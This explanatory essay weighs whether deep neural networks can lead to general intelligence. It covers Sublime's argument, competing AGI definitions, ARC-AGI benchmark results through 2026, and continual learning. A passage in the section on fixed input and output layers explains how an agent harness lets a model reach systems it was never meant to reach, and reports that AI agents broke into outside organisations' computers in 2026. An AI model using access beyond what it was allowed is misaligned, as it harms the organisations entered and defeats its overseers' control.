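# Whether deep neural networks can lead to general intelligence, and where the risk from AI lies

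## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks. Nearly every prominent AI system today runs on a deep neural network, a program of many layers of simple units whose numerical weights come from training on examples or rewards. Researchers disagree about whether such programs can ever reach AGI. In *The AI Race* (2024), Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, argues that they are a poor basis for it. Sublime therefore concludes that the threat from the race to build AI lies in the limitations of current systems, how people use them and the lack of regulation, not in AGI.

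Sublime does not number his steps. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. Nearly all leading AI systems are deep neural networks. They share that design's strengths and weaknesses, and the design will probably dominate for decades.
2. A network meets the world only through its input and output layers. Changing either means training again from scratch.
3. The standard training method works only where a smooth mathematical function can express the goal, and it has no place for hard rules or symbols.
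4. For a given network and problem, each further round of training brings less improvement, until improvement stops. A runaway growth of intelligence therefore cannot happen.
5. The reasoning, common sense and creativity that current systems seem to show come mostly from the sheer volume of their training data.
6. Conclusion about architecture: deep neural networks are poor candidates for AGI.
7. Systems far short of AGI already cause trouble. They invent facts, produce convincing fake videos, threaten jobs and give answers that nobody can easily check.
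8. Conclusion about risk: the danger lies in the faults, uses and weak regulation of such systems, and not in AGI.

The argument depends heavily on premise 1, which extends it from the networks of one year to those of the next thirty. Sublime's title refers to "current" architectures, and "poor candidates" is a modest phrase, but elsewhere in the paper he makes the stronger claim that this type of learning is incompatible with the idea of AGI. Premise 5 also has a weakness. He sorts AI into game players, image generators and chat assistants and warns that these categories are arbitrary, but later treats the existence of three categories as proof that no system is general.

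Even if networks are a poor route to AGI and current systems do harm, it does not follow that the harms Sublime lists are the only ones to fear. That conclusion also requires the premise that only a generally intelligent system could threaten people through its capabilities, rather than through its errors or people's use of it. Sublime never states this premise. He comes closest to defending it when he argues that the escaped AI of fiction is impossible because a network cannot change its own inputs and outputs.

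Part of the conclusion about risk does not depend on the claims about architecture. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, told Hendrix (2022), in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, that he worried about machine-made misinformation, radiology software that dirt on a slide could mislead, and unreliable systems with power over jobs and loans. These concerns are about systems in use, and they would remain even if a later generation of networks reached AGI.

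### From a single unit to an agent

A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a formula called the activation function. With three inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and weights w₁, w₂, w₃, the unit outputs f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃). A layer is a row of units, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The input layer receives the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer. The layers in between make the network deep. As Marcus (2018) points out in *Deep Learning*, "deep" refers to the number of layers and doesn't imply depth of understanding.

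Nobody writes the weights by hand. In gradient descent, the usual training method, a program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and shifts every weight a little in the direction that most reduces the error. For a single weight w the rule is

w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and η is the size of the step. Take one unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 0.25, and an activation function that leaves the total alone. It puts out 1. If the right answer is 2 and the error is the square of the gap, then E is 1, and the two rates of change are −2 and −4. With a step size of 0.1 the weights become 0.7 and 0.65, and the unit now puts out exactly 2.

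Real training takes longer because the same weights have to work for millions of examples. An algorithm called back-propagation calculates the rate of change for every weight, starting at the output layer and moving backwards. Sublime's third premise comes from the requirement that these rates exist. When nobody can supply a right answer for each step, developers use reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding outcomes. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with wins and losses as the training signal.

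A large language model (LLM) is a deep neural network that is first trained to predict the next piece of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this step to produce a long answer. In training, the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so developers can use enormous quantities of text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (mostly weights) and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers usually then train an LLM further by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly.

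Sublime traces hallucination, or presenting false statements as fact, to this way of producing text. A chatbot asked for references may give a real journal, plausible authors and a fitting title for a paper that does not exist, because it produces likely continuations, which may not be true.

On its own, an LLM produces text and stops. Software called a harness turns it into an agent, which is a model with a goal and tools that chooses its own sequence of actions. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools (such as a web browser or a command line) and a record of what has happened so far. The model responds with text that names a tool and gives an instruction. The harness carries out the instruction, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that the job is finished or the harness stops the process.

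Auto-GPT, a 2023 program in which GPT-4 directed other copies of itself, was an early example. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code is a far more elaborate one. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus uses leaked source code to describe a central file of 3,167 lines, much of it a single structure of if-then rules with 486 branch points.

### Three claims about what cannot reach AGI

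People who say that today's AI will not lead to AGI may have any of these in mind:

- The network thesis: no deep neural network can reach AGI, whatever its design or size.
- The LLM thesis: LLMs cannot reach AGI, though some other kind of neural network might.
- The scaling thesis: more data, parameters and computing power will not by themselves turn existing systems into AGI.

Anyone who accepts the network thesis has to accept the other two, because an enlarged LLM is still an LLM and an LLM is still a neural network. The reverse is not true, so a person can think that scaling will bring no further progress and still expect a neural network with a better design to reach general intelligence.

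Sublime comes nearest to the network thesis, with the hedges already mentioned. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, states more flatly that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms at any scale. Even this claim is limited to current paradigms. Few people defend the absolute claim about every network anyone could ever build, and proving it would take a different kind of argument from a list of present faults.

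Yann LeCun holds the LLM thesis. He is unlikely to side with critics of neural networks in general, since he received the Turing Award for work on convolutional networks, the kind behind much of computer vision. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April 2026 that the industry's bet on LLMs reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". His alternative is a system that learns from video, sound and other data to predict the results of its own actions. His company AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build it, but he expects that within five years researchers will at best know that they are on a good path. Fortune (2025) also quotes him as saying that nobody will get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Read alone, that remark commits him only to the scaling thesis, which is a milder criticism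 than the one he makes.

Marcus is harder to place. He consistently criticises scaling, and in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declares that pure scaling has failed to produce AGI. But he also thinks that a network needs to be paired with a component that handles explicit rules and symbols. In a 2026 interview, summarised by the software company Antithesis in *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he says that pure LLMs will not reach AGI without one. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call such hybrids the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning. He is therefore stricter than LeCun about networks on their own, but more relaxed about LLMs as parts of a larger system. He does not hold the network thesis, since a hybrid that reached AGI could contain a deep network.

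These positions fail under different conditions. If LeCun's company built AGI from a neural network that was not an LLM, the network thesis would be false, but the LLM thesis could still be true. If an LLM reached AGI through a new training method, without a great increase in size, the network and LLM theses would both be false, but the scaling thesis could still be true. All three would be false only if increasing an LLM's size were enough to produce AGI. A model that disappoints despite a tenfold budget supports the scaling thesis but leaves the case for the network thesis largely unchanged.

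Agents complicate the test. Marcus counts Claude Code as evidence for his side, because its if-then rules are classical symbolic programming and the product is therefore "NOT a pure LLM". He has a point, since the model and harness produce the results together, and their success does not establish what the network could do alone. But he also asserts that Claude Code is better because of its symbolic parts and not because of scaling, and he offers no comparison of the same harness with a weaker model, which could separate the two explanations. His definition of a hybrid is also broad. If ordinary code around a network is enough to make a hybrid, then almost every LLM product is one, and a limit on pure LLMs has little bearing on what people use. The purity of the network hardly matters for the conclusion about risk, because the whole system acts.

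The theses are easily confused, as coverage of one survey shows. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked researchers about the future of the field, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling existing AI systems would produce AGI (the scaling thesis). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the figure correctly, but its headline is about language models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* treats the survey as being about whether neural networks alone will be enough. According to van der Weij's post on the forum LessWrong, 475 people responded, 67 per cent of them from universities and 19 per cent from companies. The survey is decent evidence of what mostly academic researchers believed in 2025, but it doesn't show that they were right.

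### Where the dispute comes from

Symbolic AI, the older rival of neural networks, represents knowledge as explicit rules and logical relations, such as that a daughter is a child and that people love their children. Neural networks have to learn such things from examples. Frank Rosenblatt published an early network, the perceptron, in 1958. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described its limits in a book that helped discourage American funders from supporting neural networks. Interest in networks revived in the 1980s, but Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the networks of the day could not properly handle structure, such as a clause inside a sentence. Opinion shifted towards networks in 2012, when one with 60 million parameters, trained on about a million labelled pictures, achieved the best results on the image-recognition test ImageNet. Richard Sutton, a pioneer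 of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that methods that exploit computing power through search and learning keep outperforming methods that build in human knowledge. He told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". His critics reply that Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves.

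In 2018 Marcus made the case against relying on networks alone by listing ten limits of deep learning. He wrote that it needs huge amounts of data, transfers poorly to slightly altered tasks, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, struggles with inferences that a text leaves implicit, is opaque, makes little use of prior knowledge, cannot inherently tell causation from correlation, presumes a stable world, gives answers that nobody can fully trust, and is hard to engineer with. He traced many of these limits to the difficulty of generalising beyond the training examples, and nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". He wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many. In 2022 he published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which he later told Communications of the ACM was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. LeCun mocked the title. Marcus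 explained to Hendrix that by a wall he meant a serious obstacle, not the end of all progress. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Microsoft researchers claimed in a paper that it showed "sparks" of AGI, which revived the dispute for a much larger public. Sublime submitted his paper that August as a complement to theirs. The AAAI's conference reprinted his abstract unchanged in 2025, but he examined only systems from 2023 or earlier, namely GPT-4 and its contemporaries, image generators, and game programs up to AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player of 2019. The closest the paper comes to a modern agent is Auto-GPT.

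## What would count as general intelligence

Sublime expects an AGI to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, adapt to new situations, come up with new ideas, reason with common sense, and remember problems it has already met so that it doesn't repeat its mistakes. He treats consciousness as optional, since nobody knows how to test a program for it. Almost any healthy adult can do all five things. But his abstract sets the much higher standard of superintelligence, saying that AGI "will surpass by far the brightest and most gifted human minds".

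If networks cannot adapt or remember, they fail by either standard. If they start to do these things, a defender of Sublime's thesis could still cite the abstract and deny that they are AGI because they don't far surpass the best human minds. A network that equalled people at everything would then not be a counterexample, although most people in this dispute are arguing about whether such a network is possible.

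The range of tasks a system can do is separate from how well it does them. Narrow AI is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, however well it does them. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were barely articulate but general. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term AGI when the idea was disreputable, told him that the human level is "an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complained that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

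### Four definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the most abstract definition in 2007. They treat intelligence as success across all computable environments, where an environment is anything that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a maze or a card game. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

with the sum running over every computable environment μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. A game with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Nobody can calculate the total, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. The formula also has no mark for the human level. Its virtue, as Bakshi (2026),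 in *What General Intelligence Requires*, observes, is that it concerns only what a system can do and is indifferent to how anyone built it. A neural network gets no penalty for being one.

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the learner knew beforehand and how much experience it needed. By this definition, if one program reaches a given standard at a new game after ten rounds and another with the same prior knowledge needs ten million, the first is more intelligent, even though they now play equally well. Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill because a developer can bring a program to almost any level of skill at a single task by giving it enough practice or training data.

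Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind classified AI systems by performance and breadth. Above "no AI", the performance levels are Emerging (about as good as an unskilled person), Competent (at least as good as the median skilled adult), Expert (top 10 per cent), Virtuoso (top 1 per cent) and Superhuman (better than everyone). Each level can apply to a narrow system or a general one, where general means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to Bakshi, Morris and her colleagues rated the leading LLMs of the time as Emerging AGI and judged that no deployed system had reached Competent AGI.

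In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests and made each worth 10 points out of 100. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories. The separate scores are more useful than the total, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally, which allows a system to score 90 while forgetting everything from one day to the next.

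Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, distrusts scores of this sort and lists 23 properties that any general intelligence must have, each supported by at least two of the fields of AI research, anthropology, law and economics. This is closer to Sublime's method. But people are the only general intelligence anyone can study, so it is hard to tell which properties intelligence requires and which people just happen to have. Bakshi deals with this by keeping a property only if a system without it would fail at some substantial class of tasks. The list therefore still depends on performance, because a property would have to be removed if a machine succeeded at those tasks without it.

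### AlphaStar and an ordinary adult

AlphaStar is a clear example of a system that is highly skilled but not generally intelligent. Sublime writes that playing StarCraft II well requires planning, memory of recent events, quick reactions and creativity, all of which an AGI would need. AlphaStar beat leading professionals with strategies that nobody had seen in human games. Yet at first it could play only one of the game's three races (the rival species that players command), and only on maps it knew. It could not play the other races even badly, and it could not adapt to a new map, which human beginners do easily.

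AlphaStar is not generally intelligent by any of these definitions. DeepMind later trained networks for the other races and reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of players, which makes it Virtuoso on Morris's scale, but only as a narrow system. It falls short on Chollet's definition because it needed so much practice, equivalent to 200 years of human play according to Sublime. Mastering StarCraft II adds almost nothing to Legg and Hutter's sum, because the game is a single environment with a very long program. AlphaStar would get almost no points on the ten-ability score, because it cannot answer a question or read a sentence.

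But AlphaStar's failure is weak evidence against neural networks in general. DeepMind trained it on one game, and that was the only game it could play. An LLM is also a deep neural network, and it can summarise a contract and then write a poem with no change to its weights. AlphaStar may have lacked broad enough training.

Many people would fail some of these tests if we applied them as strictly as we might to a machine. An ordinary adult meets the criteria on Sublime's list but not the standard in his abstract. She does well by Chollet's measure, because people often pick up a new game or tool from a handful of examples. But Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults, and most people cannot read an X-ray, translate Portuguese or draft a will, so across that range of tasks she may be no better than Emerging. She would probably fall short of 100 on the ten-ability score too,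 since its mathematics section includes calculus.

LeCun goes further and denies that people have general intelligence. He thinks human intelligence is specialised for the problems people face, and seems general only because we rarely notice the problems we can't conceive of. As part of his argument, he points out that a grid of 100 black or white squares can form about 10³⁰ different pictures. Sorting these pictures arbitrarily into two groups would take a separate decision for each one. A human brain has perhaps 10¹⁵ connections, so it could represent only a tiny fraction of the possible sortings. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence.

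Both men can be right, because no finite system can handle every possible problem, while AGI in the ordinary sense only has to match people. LeCun prefers the term "human-level AI", but his claim that LLMs will not reach it is the same under either name.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet turned his definition into a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows pairs of small coloured grids, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might make objects fall as if under gravity, or delete everything except the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and each puzzle has a different rule and usually two to six examples (Cognizant, *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). Solvers don't need language or facts about history or science.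 According to *ARC-AGI-2*, the technical paper on the second version, basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects are enough.

AI systems did poorly on the ARC puzzles for years. The best score was 20 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched its competition and called the test "easy for humans and impossible for modern AI". Leading models now score 98.5 per cent. Cognizant, a software company, reports that a network with 75 million parameters solved about 76 per cent of the public puzzles after roughly four hours of training and testing on one processor. Its engineers trained the network from scratch on ARC data and built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into its design. This is the company's own result, but if it is correct, a narrow program can do well on a test of generality. A high score is therefore better evidence of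 general ability when the system can also do many other things.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. At launch, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 0.0 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.3 per cent, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 per cent that April. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in that year's competition reached 24.03 per cent. By July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

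ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of turn-based environments that come with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. A player has to experiment, work out how to win and then plan how to do it. The score depends on both success and the number of actions taken. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

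The best model at the launch scored about 0.5 per cent. Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these more recent scores:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
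| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

DeepSeek and Inkling both solve more than three quarters of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but almost nothing in the games. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring a rule from examples it is given without being good at finding the rule by experiment.

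One of Astra's two scores comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

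By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that under the Standard harness Astra's score ranged from 17.5 per cent at the low reasoning setting to 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter it never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning set to "none". So most of the shortfall under the Standard harness seems to come from lost memory rather than an inability to work out the rules.

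The Standard figure is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated contrast between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 mixed the two harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7 against 7.8. There is a good case for using the higher figure to compare Astra with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The scores from October and November can be compared fairly with Astra's only if the harness matches.

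People do not score 100 per cent either. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve all the environments refers to people collectively. The same was true of ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation tested on over 400 people in San Diego. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize claimed in a talk that people could solve every included puzzle, but AI Engineer's summary makes clear that this does not mean each person solved them all. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, and Astra's results come from a different set of games. Still, Astra at its best clearly outperforms an ordinary adult on this test. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and ARC Prize admits that it had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

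ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it wrote itself notes in an invented, algebra-like shorthand that recorded objects, rules and planned moves. In another set-up, where it could run its own code, it wrote separate programs to handle navigation, combat and moving guards in a maze-like game. The human players had no such tools, so comparing those runs with theirs would be unfair, but the runs show a model building what it needs for a new problem.

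### The claims of September 2026

When Astra was released, two executives with a stake in it said or suggested that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that Huang had already made such a declaration once that year.

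Kamradt said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model was the best ARC Prize had ever tested, but the foundation stated that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". This was consistent with what it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize may now be raising its standard, however. For its next tests it is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), and an ordinary adult would do poorly at both.

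Astra meets some of these definitions better than others. It is certainly more general than AlphaStar, and it adapts in the games. By Chollet's measure it is impressive if only its moves are counted, but much less so once the text it read in training or the $19,000 to $26,000 that ARC Prize spent on its best runs is included. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the whole internet. Astra's place on Morris's scale depends on whether it matches skilled adults at most non-physical tasks, which a set of games can't settle. On the ten-ability score, it is likely to be weakest at long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long inputs as a workaround for missing long-term memory, and Astra's notes, which last for only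 one game, are a similar workaround rather than continual learning.

One way to sort the disagreements is to fix a definition and check whether the parties still differ. Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. Bach says it hasn't arrived. Both know how versatile LLMs are and how much data they consume, so they largely disagree about which of those facts should count. Rebecca Johnson's objection is also largely about definitions. Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that no definition is stable enough to support a verdict on Astra. OpenAI has used two, one about outperforming people at "most economically valuable work" and the other about being generally smarter than humans. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, now calls AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

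Other claims are factual. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and anyone with access to Astra can look for them. Researchers could also check whether Astra meets OpenAI's economic definition by comparing it with workers, job by job. Agüera y Arcas also makes a factual claim when he calls language the gateway to every other ability. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the simplest version of that claim, because the models of early 2026 were fluent but scored below 1 per cent. Something besides fluency had to improve, whether in the models, their memory or both.

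By November the argument had shifted to what was still missing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published on One Useful Thing, the management professor Ethan Mollick deliberately limits his definition of AGI to an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. That leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as he says, most actual jobs. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. As far as he could tell, no public instructions existed, so the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard and wrote six playable games at the first attempt. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment sellers. He still calls it "almost" AGI because it remains well below human ability at some important part of many tasks.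 He writes that these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. One person's trials are not a systematic test, but they agree with the ARC results that the best networks are no longer narrow in the way AlphaStar was. Anyone arguing that such networks cannot lead to general intelligence now has to identify particular abilities they lack and explain why more training or a better design would not supply them.

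## Inputs, outputs and memory fixed by training

Sublime thinks neural networks cannot connect to anything new, because training fixes the structure of their input and output layers. He argues that anyone who alters these layers has to train the network again from scratch. He considers it "absolutely impossible" for a neural network to escape, as AIs do in fiction, by connecting to systems it was never supposed to reach.

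Sublime applies the same reasoning to the layers just after the input, which extract useful features from the data. In image recognition, for example, convolutional layers scan a picture for patterns of a certain size. The layers that suit photographs of cats and dogs differ from those that suit medical scans, so a network that accepts both may extract the wrong features from one of them. He also expects any AI to struggle with words and languages missing from its training.

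### What a fixed output layer can do

A computer keyboard has about 100 keys, but nobody thinks that its owner can write only about 100 things. An LLM's output layer is similar, because the model produces one token after another. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten positions allow

100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰

different sequences. Almost all of them are gibberish, but some are commands that would copy a folder to another computer or delete it.

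Once a harness carries out such commands, the model can reach any system that a command can reach, and the results come back as text through the same input layer. If no existing tool does the job, the model can write one. A text-only model has no input for a thermometer, but it can write a short program that reads the thermometer and prints the temperature. Auto-GPT worked in roughly this way, and Sublime's introduction describes it as doing complex programming tasks without much human intervention.

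His argument is sound for AlphaStar, whose outputs were moves in StarCraft II and had no meaning elsewhere. It fails for a network whose output is a language that other machines can execute. The systems such a network can reach depend on the permissions, passwords and network connections that people give the harness, and people make mistakes with these. In 2026, AI agents whose output layers were as fixed as any chatbot's broke into the computers of outside organisations.

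### Changing a trained network

Developers can change a network without training it again from scratch. The most common method is fine-tuning, which continues gradient descent from the existing weights on a smaller set of new examples. An LLM's weights already encode a great deal about language, so a few thousand examples may be enough to teach it a new format or a specialised task.

Adapters are cheaper still. Suppose that one layer's weights form a table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2021, the developer leaves W alone and trains two thin tables, B with 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,096 columns. For an input x the layer now computes

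(W + BA)x

B and A together hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. A company can keep one adapter for contracts and another for medical records, and swap them without changing W.

Developers can also give a trained LLM a new kind of input. To add pictures, they connect the LLM to an image encoder, a network already trained to turn pictures into lists of numbers. A small connecting layer converts these lists into the form the LLM uses for tokens, and the LLM then processes them as if they were extra words. The developers of LLaVA, a 2023 model that answers questions about pictures, first trained only the connecting layer, leaving the image encoder and the LLM unchanged.

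The output layer can grow too. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained an 18-layer network to recognise five kinds of object, then added five output units at a time until it covered 100. At each stage they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same objects. At first the extended network was more accurate than the new one, which is the opposite of what Sublime's claim would suggest. After 40 kinds of object it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 per cent lower.

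Sublime is partly right about retraining. Dohare and colleagues write that developers with a lot of new data to add have usually discarded the old network and trained another on the old and new data together. For an LLM, this can cost millions of dollars. But developers sometimes preferring to start again doesn't show that they must.

### The objection that learning stops at release

A stronger version of Sublime's concern about rigidity is that an LLM's weights do not change while people use it. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that the model talks to people all day and "the weights never change". *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares an LLM to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness and the last few minutes but cannot form new long-term memories.

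Sublime requires an AGI to have long-term memory, which he defines as memory of the problems it has met, specifically excluding data learned long ago. Yet his conclusion credits chat assistants with long-term memory, and game programs with more of it than people have. By his own definition, he should have credited neither with it, which would have made his case stronger.

Sutton considers the problem much more serious. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarizes his position as being that LLMs cannot learn on the job, and that continual learning will need a new architecture however large LLMs become. Sutton starts from what he calls the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complicated than any program. He concludes that whatever a program knows at release is a rough approximation, so it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. He also argues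 that an LLM in conversation has nothing to learn from, because it has no goal outside the text, nobody tells it what the right reply would have been, and it does not change when something unexpected happens.

The point about feedback is fair for casual conversation but less so for agents. A programming agent gets a fairly clear signal of right and wrong from whether its code runs and passes the tests, but it has no way to turn that signal into a lasting change.

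Patel disagrees with Sutton about whether LLMs are a good starting point, since he sees no reason why experience should not build on what they have learned from text. Sutton concedes that this could work in principle, but thinks that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get stuck there. They agree more closely about the lack of continual learning, which Patel (2025) calls "a huge bottleneck" in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed it among several missing abilities in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy*, where he predicted that AGI was still a decade away. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *Andrej Karpathy* that Karpathy's standard for an agent is an employee or intern whom one might hire. Someone in that role would need to remember what they learned from one day to the next.

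AI companies spend heavily on training models to use particular software, such as web browsers and Excel. In a December 2025 essay, reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. The first claim is weak, because even if every copy of a model could learn Excel for itself, it would be more efficient to teach one and copy it a million times. Sutton himself expects people to copy experienced robots for this reason. The second claim is better, because people do not need a special course for every program they might open.

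### Context, retrieval and notes

The usual reply is that a model can remember things without changing its weights. If a user at an accountancy firm writes in the prompt that one client wants its invoices in Swiss francs, the model will follow this for the rest of the conversation. This is called in-context learning. It also works for new tasks, since a few worked examples in a prompt are often enough for the model to continue the pattern. The model retains what it learns this way only while the text remains in the context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once.

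With retrieval, software keeps the firm's documents in a searchable store and copies the relevant ones into the prompt when somebody asks about that client. The model can also write the fact to a notes file, which the harness supplies at the start of the next conversation. Both methods keep the information outside the network, so without the store or the file, the model has no more information than it had before.

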